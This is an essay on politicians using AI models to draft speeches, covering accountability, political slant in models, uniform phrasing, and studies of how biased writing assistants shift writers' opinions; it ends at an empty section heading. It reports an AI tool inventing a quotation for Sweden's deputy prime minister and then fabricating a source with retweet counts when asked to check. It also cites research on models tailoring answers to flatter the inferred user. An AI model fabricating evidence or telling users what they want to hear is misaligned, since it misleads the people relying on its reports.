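Suppose an MP speaks for a bill to allow blocks of flats near railway stations without the local council's approval. He says it will provide 40,000 more homes in ten years, a figure that assumes 80 homes at each of 500 stations. An opponent asks how many of those homes councils would have approved anyway. She also reminds him that two years ago he campaigned against flats beside a station in his constituency.

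To answer her on the numbers, he has to know how the figure was calculated. If councils would have approved 30 of every 80 homes anyway, the bill adds only 500 × 50, or 25,000. He could accept that and argue that 25,000 homes are still worth having. Her point about his campaign is that he has been inconsistent. Muhammad, in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, explains the philosopher Robert Brandom's view that people who give reasons take on commitments, and can lose their right to a claim when it conflicts with something else they hold. To regain that right, the MP has to explain what was different about that station, or admit that he has changed his mind.

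If the politician wrote the speech from his own notes, he probably worked out the 40,000 figure himself and has thought about the old campaign, because he knew someone would bring it up, so he can answer both points. But if he copied the figure from a newspaper, he is no better prepared to defend it than if an aide had copied it for him.

Now suppose an aide drafted the speech and spent an hour questioning the MP as an opponent would. The MP may answer better than if he had worked alone, because the aide had no reason to avoid questions that made him uncomfortable. The MP might also have learned about the 30 homes in time to change the figure to 25,000.

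If an AI writes a draft from his own outline, he can defend the points he supplied, such as the shortage of homes in his constituency and his belief that young families matter more than the view from the station. But if the chatbot added the figure of 40,000, he can only repeat it or withdraw it. He would have to find out what supports each point he didn't supply, and he could ask an aide, or the chatbot itself, to put hostile questions to him.

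A politician who delivers an AI draft without reading it beforehand will probably be stuck if asked about a number in it, though he might improvise something about a campaign he remembers. He would be just as stuck if an aide had written the draft. But a member who had worked on housing for twenty years could probably read out a housing speech he had never seen and defend most of it.

### Party lines, ministers' briefs and reasons learned late

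One objection is that politicians who recite a party line, as they did long before AI, would fail this test too. Probably few of the Canadian MPs who read out their leaders' talking points could defend every line. People who hold the view can accept that these politicians fail, because it would be prejudice against machines to condemn a politician who can't defend an AI draft but excuse one who can't defend a human scriptwriter's.

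Accepting this view does mean condemning much of what happens in modern legislatures. A defender of parties could reply that the party as a whole is answerable. Voters mostly choose between parties, and a backbencher who reads the party's lines on pensions has a pensions spokesperson who can answer for them. This is a good reply when listeners understand that he is speaking for his party. Instead of reading the lines, he could honestly say that he isn't an expert on pensions but trusts his colleagues' judgment, and explain why. Marsili allows a speaker to defer in this way. But he can't present the party's detailed arguments as his own and then refer every question to somebody else. He also casts his own vote, and his constituents can fairly ask him, rather than the spokesperson, to explain it.

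Ministers raise a different difficulty, because they can't master every brief. A health minister may speak about vaccines on Monday and hospital roofs on Tuesday, and no one person could explain all the evidence behind both. But a minister can defer to engineers on how long a roof will last. At Westminster, officials sit near the chamber to pass notes to ministers, and one who doesn't know an answer can promise to send it in writing. Gutmann and Thompson also accept that people may rely on experts, if the experts explain the basis of their conclusions in terms others can understand and there is independent reason to trust them.

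A minister can defer to others on only some questions. He can ask the engineers how long the roofs will last, but not whether to repair them before hiring nurses, because voters elected his government to make that choice. He should be able to say why he made it, what he gave up for it, and roughly what evidence would change his mind. When he defers on a detail, the referrals must end with somebody who can explain it. If he refers a question to his officials and they rely on a draft that nobody understands, the reason he gives is unowned, and the exclusion rule would strike it out.

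A politician who learns his reasons after somebody else has written the text is a harder case. He passes the test in *Unowned Reasons* as long as he has learned them by the time he relies on them, as Reagan had with the Berlin Wall line. Experiments on whether writing helps people think may show how a politician can best learn his reasons, but he needs them whatever the results.

Still, a competent barrister can learn to defend almost any position in a day. A politician who studies a finished speech to get through an interview may end up with good answers but no better judgment. *The Decision No One Authored* (2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, describes a subtler version of this problem, in which someone has full power to override an AI system and is answerable for the outcome, yet never examines how the system framed the choice. The MP in the housing example could learn every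 figure in a draft that blames the housing problem purely on a shortage of buildings, and never ask whether his constituents' stagnant wages were the bigger problem.

That danger also exists with human speechwriters, and the best protection is to learn the reasons while the text can still change. An MP who asks before his speech where the 40,000 came from can correct the figure or drop the argument, but once he has spoken he has a position to protect.

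## Whether an AI drafter differs from a human speechwriter

Suppose a backbencher used to read out speeches written by his researcher and now reads out speeches written by a language model. He is still the animator and the principal, he still casts his own vote, and his constituents can still blame him if he says something false. Anyone who accepted the researcher's speeches seems to have no reason to object to the new ones.

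The argument for treating AI drafters like human speechwriters is strong for routine speeches, since many backbenchers were already reading out texts by researchers or party leaders. Bormann's charge of deception applies equally to both, because listeners overrate the speaker's ability whether a person or an AI wrote the speech. A politician can adopt either text, and an opponent can ask him to defend it.

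Critics who accept human speechwriters but object to AI drafting therefore have to identify what changes when the writer is a machine, and they often start with responsibility.

### Refusing, resigning and taking the blame

A speechwriter can refuse to write a false claim, warn her boss about it, or resign and tell people why. Her boss can sack her for a mistake, and she can take the blame in public, as a staff writer did over Melania Trump's convention speech. A language model has no job or reputation to lose, so blaming it punishes nobody.

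AI models do decline some requests. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* reports that two of the seven chatbots its researchers tested, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, repeatedly refused to answer political quizzes. But an aide whose request is refused can switch to another product in a minute. A speechwriter's refusal may make the politician reconsider, because replacing her takes time and she may tell others about the request.

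Speechwriters may not refuse very often, since most of the political writers in Świątczak-Wasilewska's survey would write a speech against their own convictions. Writing a lie is more serious, though, and involving more people helps guard against it. A minister who prepares a speech with a speechwriter needs the writer to go along with the lie, while a minister who prompts a chatbot himself needs no one else to. If an aide does the prompting and reads the draft, the office keeps most of this protection.

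Using AI may also change how people assign credit and blame. *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* (Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues, 2023) argues that someone can deserve blame for a harmful text merely through carelessness, but deserves credit for a good one only if they put in some effort, talent or sacrifice. On this view, a politician who issues an AI draft unchecked would deserve blame if it misleads people but little credit if it is brilliant. *What Makes Creation Human* (2026) describes such users as "losing on both sides".

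Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, tested this on 1,802 people in four countries. Participants read about Robin, who skimmed a blog post and published it. The post was either useful or full of harmful disinformation. Robin had written it by hand, with an ordinary chatbot, or with a chatbot personalised using Robin's earlier writing. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much credit or blame Robin deserved. The table shows how the ratings for each chatbot differed from those for writing by hand.

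| Country | Credit, ordinary chatbot | Credit, personalised chatbot | Blame, ordinary chatbot | Blame, personalised chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | −18.5 | −4.2 | +11.4 | +13.2 |
| United States | −24.7 | −7.2 | +5.5 | +2.7 |
| China | −11.8 | −6.7 | −3.1 | +2.2 |

Robin received less credit for using the ordinary chatbot in all three countries. The only other statistically significant differences were the two increases in blame in the United Kingdom. A programming error spoiled the handwritten comparison in Singapore, but participants there gave the user of the personalised chatbot 17.6 points more credit than the user of the ordinary one.

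Nobody in this experiment read about a human ghostwriter, so it can't show that a politician loses more credit by using a chatbot than by using a speechwriter. The result for personalised chatbots also applies poorly to politicians. Some participants said they credited Robin because the model drew on Robin's own work. But a model given ten years of a politician's speeches may be drawing mostly on his speechwriters' work, in which case listeners who credited him for the same reason would again be wrong.

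The lost credit seems to concern ability more than morals. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) asked 139 people why a man called John had used AI to write parts of a message. Of the 145 reasons it identified, 84 concerned competence (such as trouble finding words or laziness), 52 concerned his circumstances, and only nine concerned bad character or coldness.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies in which about 1,800 people judged a two-member bank team that had made a lending mistake. Nothing showed which member had caused it. Participants rated a person who worked with an AI 7 to 14 points out of 100 higher for responsibility than a person who worked with another person, apparently because they thought the AI had less freedom to choose. They did so even when they had to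 imagine being the one working with the AI. A politician and his speechwriter aren't equal partners, and the politician already takes most of the blame, so the effect on him is probably smaller. Still, he is unlikely to gain much by blaming the chatbot.

People who write with AI seem to feel less responsible for the text. In *The Value, Benefits, and Concerns of Generative AI-Powered Assistance in Writing* (2024), participants who received AI-generated content were less willing to take responsibility if critics found the final text deceptive, plagiarised or discriminatory. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) found that people didn't feel they owned the text that GPT-3, an older model, wrote for them, but often didn't credit the AI. In a second study with 96 participants, people thought a human ghostwriter owned the text more than an AI did, but gave similar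 excuses for leaving out either name.

Personalisation may not help with this. It restored the credit other people gave Robin, but *AI Personalization Paradox* (2026) found that personalised AI weakened writers' sense of autonomy and ownership. A politician could then get credit for a speech he feels little need to defend.

### The same drafter for every party

A speechwriter usually works for one side, but Labour and Conservative offices may use the same few AI models. Any political slant in those models could then appear in both parties' speeches.

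*IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) describes a test close to what a politician's office does. The researchers combined 3,916 kinds of writing request from real users' chats, such as "write a blog about", with 212 political issues, and gave a large sample of the combinations to eight models available in November 2024. Every model took the same position most of the time on at least 70% of the issues, though nobody had asked it to take one. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini was consistently neutral on 69 issues and consistently for or against on 111. Few people want balance on some of those 111, such as domestic violence, but others, such as gender-inclusive language, were contested. The models leaned in very similar ways. On 20 issues compared with US public opinion, all eight were closer to Democratic voters than to Republican voters.

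Tests of newer models also mostly find a left lean. *PoliticsBench* (2026) scored eight models from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven scored between 19 and 39, and Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, averaged about −8, which could be due to chance. *The Washington Post* put political questions to six models in 2026 and found that even Grok and Arya, which their makers present as conservative alternatives, leaned left more often than not. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stood out, presenting both sides in 93% of cases.

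Both Republicans and Democrats also saw a left-leaning bias in models' answers, according to *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025). But *Measuring Perceived Slant*, the study behind that report, warns that people sometimes see a slant in plain facts.

These tests probably overstate the problem for a political office. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions* (2026) points out that most of them use questionnaires designed for people, not the tasks a politician's staff would set. An office also tells the model which side to take, and Röttger and colleagues found that instructions could get models to take any position on most issues, though strong leanings were harder to shift.

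A model may also adjust its answers to the user without being told to. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models three standard political tests and changed only what the questioner said about himself. The 30,990 answers varied with the questioner in ways that a fixed ideology can't explain. A Conservative office that identifies itself may therefore get more conservative drafts than the usual tests suggest.

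The remaining risk lies in the details nobody specified, such as which arguments come first and which objections the speech answers. It is greatest when an aide hasn't settled the position, like the one in Everett who asked what the mayor should say. The language of the request can also matter. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on 24 issues and found that changing the language shifted their positions more than any other method. In a bilingual parliament, two aides could make the same request in different languages and get drafts with different slants.

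A small slant matters more when everyone shares it. Suppose each of 650 MPs has a human speechwriter whose own politics typically lie 25 points from the centre on the *PoliticsBench* scale, in either direction at random. Their leanings mostly cancel out, so the average across the chamber is typically only about one point from the centre (25/√650). If all 650 MPs use models that lean 25 points to the left, the average is 25 points to the left. Human speechwriters aren't that independent, since many go to the same conferences and read the same newspapers. But opposing parties hire people with opposing views, and if they shared a model they would have to instruct it to produce that difference.

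### Speeches that sound alike

Drafts can also resemble each other in their ideas and phrasing, whichever side they take. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to every open-ended request, then picked out the 50 most similar answers. On average, these came from about eight different models. All 50 could come from one model if each model's answers were entirely distinctive, while chance would spread them over about 22 models, or 25 × (1 − (24/25)⁵⁰), if the models were interchangeable. So the models overlapped a good deal but were still distinguishable.

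*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind* (2026) disputes the original paper's best-known example, in which models asked for a metaphor about time gave answers in two tight clusters. Its researchers repeated the exercise with 12 topics and found more than two clusters for each. They also object that the original paper compared answers to the same request with answers to different requests, which are bound to be less alike.

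Comparing models with people avoids that objection. Wenger and Kenett (2026), cited in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), found that models' answers to standard creativity tests were much more alike than people's. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) found that models' outputs were similar in most of the 13 languages it covered, and more so in languages the models handled badly. Parliaments that work in smaller languages may therefore get the most uniform drafts.

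None of these studies compared speeches drafted for rival parties, and speeches written by humans often sound alike too. Canadian MPs who read out their leaders' talking points are supposed to sound alike. But party lines have this effect only within a party, while a shared model could also make opponents sound alike. Tom Tugendhat, the Conservative MP who complained about it in the Commons, said he had listened for three hours to speeches with the same telltale phrases.

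### Suppliers abroad

He was speaking to Dunn (2026) for *The silent coup*, a report in the British magazine *New Statesman*. The report raises another worry about shared models, that most of them come from American and Chinese companies. Dunn argues that if officials, advisers and MPs all use the same software to write and condense emails, briefings and speeches, the software takes power from the people who used to do that thinking.

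Governments and the owners of AI models already try to shape what the models write. Donald Trump has issued an executive order against "woke" AI in the federal government, Chinese law requires chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and xAI has instructed Grok to avoid woke answers. Outsiders can also influence models by filling the web with text that developers then use for training. In October 2025 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, put hundreds of questions about Russia's invasion of Ukraine to four chatbots. Nearly a fifth of the answers cited Russian state media or sources that others have linked to Russian intelligence.

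An AI developer's influence on the drafts a politician's office receives is hard to see. When Devon Energy drafted Scott Pruitt's letter to federal regulators, the text could eventually be traced to the company. But if a developer changes its chatbot's hidden instructions, the office may see only slightly different drafts.

But Dunn's evidence mainly shows that suppliers could steer political texts, not that any has steered an MP's speech. Röttger and colleagues tested Chinese and American models and found that they leaned the same way on the vast majority of issues, so a supplier's nationality doesn't seem to explain most of the slant. An office can also limit its dependence on a supplier by downloading a model and running it on its own computers, where the developer can't change it, though any slant from its training would remain. Seven of the eight models in that test could be downloaded.

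### Invented quotations

In June 2025 Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, spoke at Almedalen, an annual political festival. She read out quotations in which feminists described men as violent or dangerous, including one attributed to the journalist Elina Pahnke about men's power crushing lives. In August Pahnke wrote in the newspaper *Aftonbladet* that she couldn't remember writing it or find any trace of it. The Local's *Sweden's Deputy PM admits to using fake AI quote in landmark speech* (2025) reports that Busch apologised and admitted that an AI tool had made it up. Her team had asked the tool for the quotation's source, and it had cited a 2017 magazine article and a deleted tweet, with its numbers of likes and retweets.

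A human researcher could have made the first mistake. Pahnke noted that the line resembled a colleague's headline, "Misogyny is not abstraction - it kills women", and someone quoting from memory might easily attach the wrong name. But a researcher who had misremembered would probably have looked for the article, failed to find it and admitted the mistake. One who made up the retweet count would have known she was lying and could have lost her job. The AI tool, when asked to check its work, produced more false evidence.

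Human carelessness can do worse damage. The Local's *How Swedish PM's public event became a breeding ground for disinformation* (2023) describes how a well-known Swedish politician's unchecked post on X led people to mistake an elderly-care worker for a gang leader. The man feared that someone might attack him. The newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* also had to publish a correction and an apology, so working with professional journalists does not rule out such errors.

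AI makes plausible errors easier to produce, and other people may have to fix them. According to the OECD's *AI-Generated Legislative Drafts Overwhelm US Congressional Lawyers*, congressional lawyers spend longer correcting AI-drafted bills than they would spend writing them from scratch. That page is an AI-generated summary of news coverage, which is a reason for some caution. Models can also have outdated information. Dunn reports that after American forces entered Venezuela in January 2026, ChatGPT told a journalist that no invasion had happened.

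An office can prevent nearly all errors in an AI draft's quotations and figures by opening every source and confirming that the quotation or figure is there. It should check a speechwriter's draft the same way, although a speechwriter can say which claims she is unsure of and usually has a reason to be honest about it.

### Knowing the politician

Ted Sorensen worked with Kennedy for eleven years and knew him as no newcomer could have. But some of what a speechwriter knows is on record. The speechwriter Evie learned a governor's phrasing from transcripts, which a language model can also use.

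Koniaris, Tsipi and Tsanakas (2025), in *ParliaBench*, tested how much past speeches help. They trained five small language models further on 447,778 speeches from the UK Parliament, and compared the speeches the models wrote before and after this training. To judge whether a speech suited its party, they used software that turns a text into a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar lists. They averaged the lists for each party and measured how close a new speech came to the right average. They also scored its position from left to right:

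score = similarity × (1 − distance/12)

The similarity is between the speech and the political group it most resembles. The distance is the gap between that group and the intended one, on a scale from −6 (far left) to +6 (far right). A speech with a similarity of 0.8 to a group six steps from its target would score 0.8 × (1 − 6/12), or 0.4. Training on real speeches improved most of the measures.

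A speech scores higher on these measures the more it resembles what a party has already said. The Redfern speech might have scored badly, because no Australian prime minister had said anything like it before. The measures also compare a speech with a whole party's speeches rather than with one politician's.

The models available to offices in late 2026 are far more capable than those five, and an office can include a politician's speeches, articles and letters with each request. The model can then probably match his style and recorded positions at least as well as a new member of staff. It won't have information that nobody wrote down, such as his private regret over a vote or his promise to stay out of a local dispute. An office could put much of this into notes, but it might not want to, since such material can become public, as the chat logs from Washington state did.

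A loyal speechwriter also tells her boss things he doesn't want to hear. Törnberg and Schimmel's findings are worrying because a model that adapts to its user may leave out the objection the politician most needs to consider. An aide can ask the model for objections, but only if she thinks to. Human staff flatter politicians too, and a chatbot told to attack a minister's favourite line may do so more readily than a junior aide.

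### The chatbot that answered as an MP

Someone in the office can read a drafted speech or letter before it goes out. In August 2025 Mark Sewards, a Labour MP from Leeds, released a chatbot that answered constituents without this review. He had received more than 6,000 messages in his first three months in Parliament and said that one person couldn't answer them all. The company Neural Voice built the chatbot, which imitated his voice and introduced itself as "AI Mark Sewards, Labour MP for Leeds South West and Morley".

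*Mark Sewards, a British politician made an AI clone of himself*, Miller's report for *The Washington Post*, describes several conversations with the clone. It gave a careful answer in favour of a two-state solution for Israel and the Palestinians, but no answer on when Britain would recognise a Palestinian state. It would not comment on Donald Trump or on Keir Starmer, the prime minister and Sewards's party leader. When Miller asked which issues mattered most to Sewards's constituents, it replied that the information wasn't in its knowledge base. Neural Voice's chief executive said the chatbot would make the MP more accessible, but one angry respondent told Sewards it made him even less accessible.

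The chatbot was closer to a spokesperson than a ghostwriter, since its name and greeting disclosed what it was. Ludwig's account of proxy assertion helps show what was wrong with it. A machine can commit an organisation, as a ticket machine commits a railway to carry a passenger, because people accept that arrangement. But a ticket machine sells tickets on fixed terms, whereas this chatbot composed new answers to questions that Sewards had never heard. He could therefore disown any answer that went beyond his instructions, but constituents couldn't tell which answers those were, and couldn't reliably find out by asking the chatbot what its instructions were.

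The difference between drafting and speaking for someone therefore depends on whether a person can change or reject the words before the public receives them. If Sewards's staff had used the same software to suggest replies and read each one before sending it, the replies would have been drafts. A human press officer also speaks for her boss without getting his approval for each sentence, but she can use her judgment, ring him when she isn't sure, and explain herself afterwards.

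In *The Perfect Politician*, the philosopher Theodore Lechterman writes that a chatbot might be able to answer constituents' questions, draft bills and vote, but he thinks it could not negotiate compromises, manage staff or judge people's problems without human supervision. Constituents who contact their MP, however, often want his attention or help as well as information, and even a chatbot that answers well can offer only information.

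Politicians can also delegate too much before any drafting begins. In 2023 a New York assemblyman asked an AI tool what legislation he should propose, then introduced a housing bill that AI had written. Pelissero, in *Representative Democracy Requires the Responsible Use of AI*, objects that the assemblyman took direction from a technology instead of from his constituents. Lobbyists and aides suggest bills too, so the important question is whether he asked local tenants if the idea was any good before he adopted it.

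### What a careful office can change

An AI drafter differs from a human speechwriter mostly in degree. A chatbot's invented quotation is an old kind of mistake in a more convincing form, and a politician's office can catch it by checking the source. The office can reduce slant by settling its position and main reasons before anyone writes a prompt, which is good practice with a human speechwriter too. It can also give the AI much of the knowledge a new speechwriter would lack, though perhaps not what a trusted one learns over ten years.

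Responsibility is a difference in kind between AI drafters and human speechwriters, because a model can't resign in protest or take the blame. An office can make up for most of this by making a named person responsible for checking each draft, with the authority to stop it. Having someone approve each reply would also avoid the problem with Sewards's chatbot.

Shared supply is also a difference of kind, because one chatbot can draft for all 650 MPs at once and no speechwriter could. It is the hardest difference for a careful office to deal with, because its effect depends on what other offices do. An MP can write his own outline, use several models and rewrite the result, but he can't stop his opponents from sending the same request to the same chatbot.

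## Whether drafting a speech is part of thinking it through

Many writers find out what they think by writing it down. If politicians do too, those who hand their speeches to an aide or a chatbot lose a chance to work out their views, even when the draft is accurate and they agree with every line. Allen, who found a sharp rise in AI-written speeches in the Senedd, says one of the obvious arguments against them is that writing makes politicians think harder about their subject.

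The claim is that a writer composing an argument finds where it is weak, has to choose between things he would like to say, and sometimes changes his mind, so someone who skips the writing knows less about his own position. The MP who said that a bill would bring 40,000 homes near railway stations would have had to work out the figure to write that passage himself, and he might have wondered how many of those homes councils would have approved anyway. If he only read the finished paragraph, he could agree with it without ever thinking of that question.

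The objection that a politician who delegates drafting skips some of the thinking is separate from Bormann's objection that the audience is misled. A politician who announces that ChatGPT wrote his speech deceives nobody, but he has still skipped the writing. One who works through three drafts himself and then delivers his speechwriter's better version may get too much credit for the prose, but he has done the thinking. The objection also goes further than requiring politicians to be able to defend what they say, since a politician who has learned all the answers may still hold a worse position than he would have reached by writing.

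### Settling policy in a draft

Governments often make up their minds while drafting speeches. Ministers and officials can leave a meeting with different ideas of what they agreed, but someone has to choose the speech's wording by a set date, so they discover their disagreements when they read the draft.

Lyndon Johnson's television address on Vietnam of 31 March 1968 is a good example. After communist forces attacked towns and cities across South Vietnam in the Tet Offensive two months earlier, Johnson's speechwriter Harry McPherson was working on a firm speech about the war. On 28 March Clark Clifford, the new defence secretary, went through the draft with McPherson, the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, and other advisers. Clifford told them the president could not give it because too much of the country had turned against the war.

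McPherson then wrote an alternative. The old draft began with the war in Vietnam, while the new one began with peace in Vietnam and announced an end to the bombing of most of the North. He sent Johnson both. When the president phoned the next morning to change a passage, McPherson could tell from the page that Johnson was editing the peace draft. Johnson added the ending, in which he said he would not run for another term. A former aide, Horace Busby, had helped him write it.

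Clifford and McPherson both told this story in their memoirs, and both preferred the speech Johnson gave, so they may exaggerate how much the redrafting achieved. Johnson's memoir credits Rusk with suggesting a bombing halt weeks earlier. Still, the idea became policy only when the president had two texts in front of him and had to pick one.

Johnson wrote neither draft, though. The episode is good evidence that an administration can think by drafting, but much weaker evidence that the speaker has to write the draft himself. Most of the thinking seems to have come from Clifford's objection and the choice Johnson then had to make. A chatbot could have produced the war draft in a minute without doing harm, if Clifford had still read it and objected. The danger is that a fluent draft that took no effort will be delivered without a meeting to discuss it.

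### Writing with a model that takes sides

Experiments offer some evidence on how drafting affects the writer. In an early one, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. Whenever the others paused, they saw suggested continuations from GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly told to argue for one side.

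People whose assistant praised social media were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that it was good, and the critical assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, against 35% of the unaided writers. The favourable assistant shifted opinions by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19, which are usually considered small effects. When the model agreed with the writer, only 10% noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced.

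The researchers chose a topic on which few people have entrenched views, which probably made the shift larger. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports a later experiment on more contentious issues, such as the death penalty and whether felons should vote. A Cornell University team had more than 2,500 people write short essays, some of them with a biased assistant. Those with the assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale. Even people who accepted none of its suggestions shifted, and warning participants didn't help.

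The same team also showed some participants the AI's arguments as a plain list. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that the list changed people's views less than writing with the suggestions did. This is fairly direct support for the idea that writing affects a person's opinions in a way that reading does not, but it doesn't show that writing improves them. Jakesch and colleagues suggest that people without firm views may partly infer what they think from what they have just written. If so, writing would strengthen their belief in a bad argument as easily as in a good one.

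For *Reactive Writers* (2026), Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues replayed 19 people's AI-assisted writing sessions and asked them what they had been thinking at each point. Writers began by recalling their own experiences, but once suggestions appeared, they considered whether they agreed with them instead of what they themselves thought. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media and ended up accepting criticisms of it because "they weren't wrong". Another disliked the suggestions and spent the essay arguing against them, so the AI still determined its subject. Nearly all felt in control because they could reject any sentence, but they had no say over which ideas the assistant offered.

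The researchers also analysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. People with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% faster than unaided writers, apparently because reading suggestions took up much of the time they saved. They wrote about a narrower range of topics.

This evidence has some weaknesses. One researcher, Mor Naaman, worked on all three projects, and two of the projects share data, so they are not independent replications. The researchers also told the assistants to argue for one side, whereas an ordinary chatbot's slant is weaker and less consistent. Politicians may be harder to influence, because they have voted on many of these issues and would face consequences for changing their minds. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, has published doubts that expertise protects people from this kind of influence, but none of these experiments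 tested legislators.

Telling people which way a model leans may work better than a general warning. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2,144 Americans discussed economic policy with a version of ChatGPT instructed to change their minds. It persuaded them less if they had read that its training data favoured the other party. But it is easier to be on guard in an open argument, as they were, than when a model is helping to finish a sentence.

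In a political office, a chatbot is more likely to reinforce the politician's view than to change it. The office tells it which side to take, so its suggestions will mostly agree with him. People in the 2023 experiment most readily accepted suggestions that matched their own views, and found those the most balanced. The politician may become surer of his position without having met a single objection to it.

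### What student writers remember

In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) had 54 participants write essays in three sessions, 18 using ChatGPT, 18 using a search engine and 18 using no tools. When the researchers asked them to quote from their own essays, 83% of the ChatGPT group couldn't do it, against 11% in the other groups, Education Week (2025) reports. That is 15 people against two in each of the other groups, a gap too large to blame on chance. The ChatGPT users were also less sure that the essays were theirs.

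Most of the publicity went to the brain recordings, which the researchers read as a sign that ChatGPT users were less mentally engaged. This evidence is much weaker. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculate that a study of this design needed about 159 participants, and point out that weaker connections between brain regions can also reflect a change of strategy or lower motivation. They also found contradictions, including one between the results section and the discussion over which group quoted its essays better after 18 of the participants swapped methods in a fourth session.

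They also doubt that quoting a sentence measures understanding. Someone can forget the wording of a letter his lawyer wrote and still say what he wanted it to achieve.

 

For a politician, being able to explain a speech's argument matters more than remembering its wording. Stanković and colleagues note that Kosmyna and colleagues asked participants about their arguments but published no results for that question.

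Other research on memory and ownership points the same way. *When disclosure rules are not enough*, a 2026 review, describes a randomised experiment by Barcaui (2025) in which undergraduates who studied with unrestricted access to ChatGPT did worse on a test 45 days later than those who used traditional methods. In *NIRVANA* (2026), students who led the writing of their essays felt more ownership than those who shared the work with a chatbot or let it write everything. But the students chose how to work, so those who cared most about their essays may have written more of them. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) cites evidence that people who have to write longer prompts lose less of their sense of ownership, which suggests that effort matters as well as authorship.

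Results from student essays are only a rough guide to politicians. A student writes on an assigned topic under a time limit, hands in the essay and forgets it. A politician reads his speech aloud, perhaps after rehearsing it, may repeat its arguments for months, and often knows the subject already. The student results probably apply best when a politician speaks once, on a subject new to him, from a text he received that morning, as backbenchers fairly often do.

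### Editing, rehearsing and arguing with a draft

Defenders of drafting help can reply that people also think when they edit, rehearse or argue with a text. Johnson thought through his Vietnam speech that way, as Reagan did the Berlin Wall line. A finished draft can even make thinking easier, because flaws are easier to see in a bad paragraph than in a vague intention.

Editing a draft works as a way of thinking through a speech only if people argue with the draft, and many don't. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to rate their agreement with political propositions, list their reasons and write a paragraph on each. An AI model then wrote its own paragraph from a participant's rating, reasons or paragraph, and the participant could edit it until it reflected their opinion.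 Participants changed it only 23% of the time, usually very little, and preferred it to their own paragraph 63% of the time.

Readers who didn't know which paragraphs were written with AI rated the AI-assisted writers 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident on a 100-point scale. Most writers had said they wouldn't want AI to make their politics look more extreme. Warning a new group of writers about this effect beforehand did not make them edit more.

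These people had already composed their own arguments, so thinking about a subject evidently doesn't make someone edit carefully. How much they gave the model did matter. Across 20 measures, readers' impressions shifted by an average of 10.5 points when the model had only a numerical rating, 10.2 when it had the writer's bullet points, and between 4.8 and 6.0 when it had the full paragraph. A politician who gives a chatbot a short outline may have done some useful thinking, but he shouldn't expect the outline to keep the draft close to what he would have said.

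However, about half of those who preferred the AI's paragraph said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did. Good prose may have flattered them, though some people know what they think but write badly. For such people, writing may be more a test of skill than a way of thinking.

A chatbot can also help someone think if he doesn't use it for drafting. *Prober.ai* (2026) describes a writing tool that asks the writer questions about his argument but will not write or rewrite any of it. An office can get much the same help by asking an ordinary chatbot for the five strongest objections to a speech. Naaman told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before he asks AI for help, so that he knows the idea started with him. The 2026 review supports that order, finding that people who came up with ideas before using ChatGPT to develop them did best on a later task without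 it.

Allen raised the most practical objection, that many members were already reading out a researcher's text, so they can't lose the benefit of writing their own speeches. But the researcher learned from writing them where the figures came from and which arguments were weak, so she could brief the member before the debate. If she now asks an AI for the speech and prints the result, there may be nobody left in the office who has thought it through.

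### Kristersson's second opinions

In August 2025 the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper *Dagens Industri* that he often used AI tools for a second opinion. He asked them questions such as what others had done and "should we think the complete opposite?" (Thanh Danh, 2025, *AI in government?*). The newspaper *Aftonbladet* questioned why he would ask a chatbot when he had a large, well-paid staff of experts (Maraloi, 2025, *In the Age of Artificial Persuasion*). Others worried about the security of what he typed.

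Kristersson was describing consultation, which is different from having a chatbot compose an argument. A politician who asks whether to think the opposite already holds a view. The question invites an objection to it, as Clifford's intervention did, and he has to decide what to do with the answer. A politician who asks a chatbot for a speech on nuclear power gets a position and the reasons for it before he has worked out either.

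The difference is less clear with his other question. If he asks what other countries have done before he has a view, the chatbot's list may become the range of options he considers, much as the suggestions in *Reactive Writers* determined the topics of people's essays. Consulting a chatbot can also influence his view, since the Cornell participants who accepted none of the AI's suggestions still moved towards its position. So it matters a good deal whether he forms a view before he opens the chatbot. The same is true of asking a human adviser, though an adviser's colleagues usually know which way she leans.

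### Questioning legislators about their speeches

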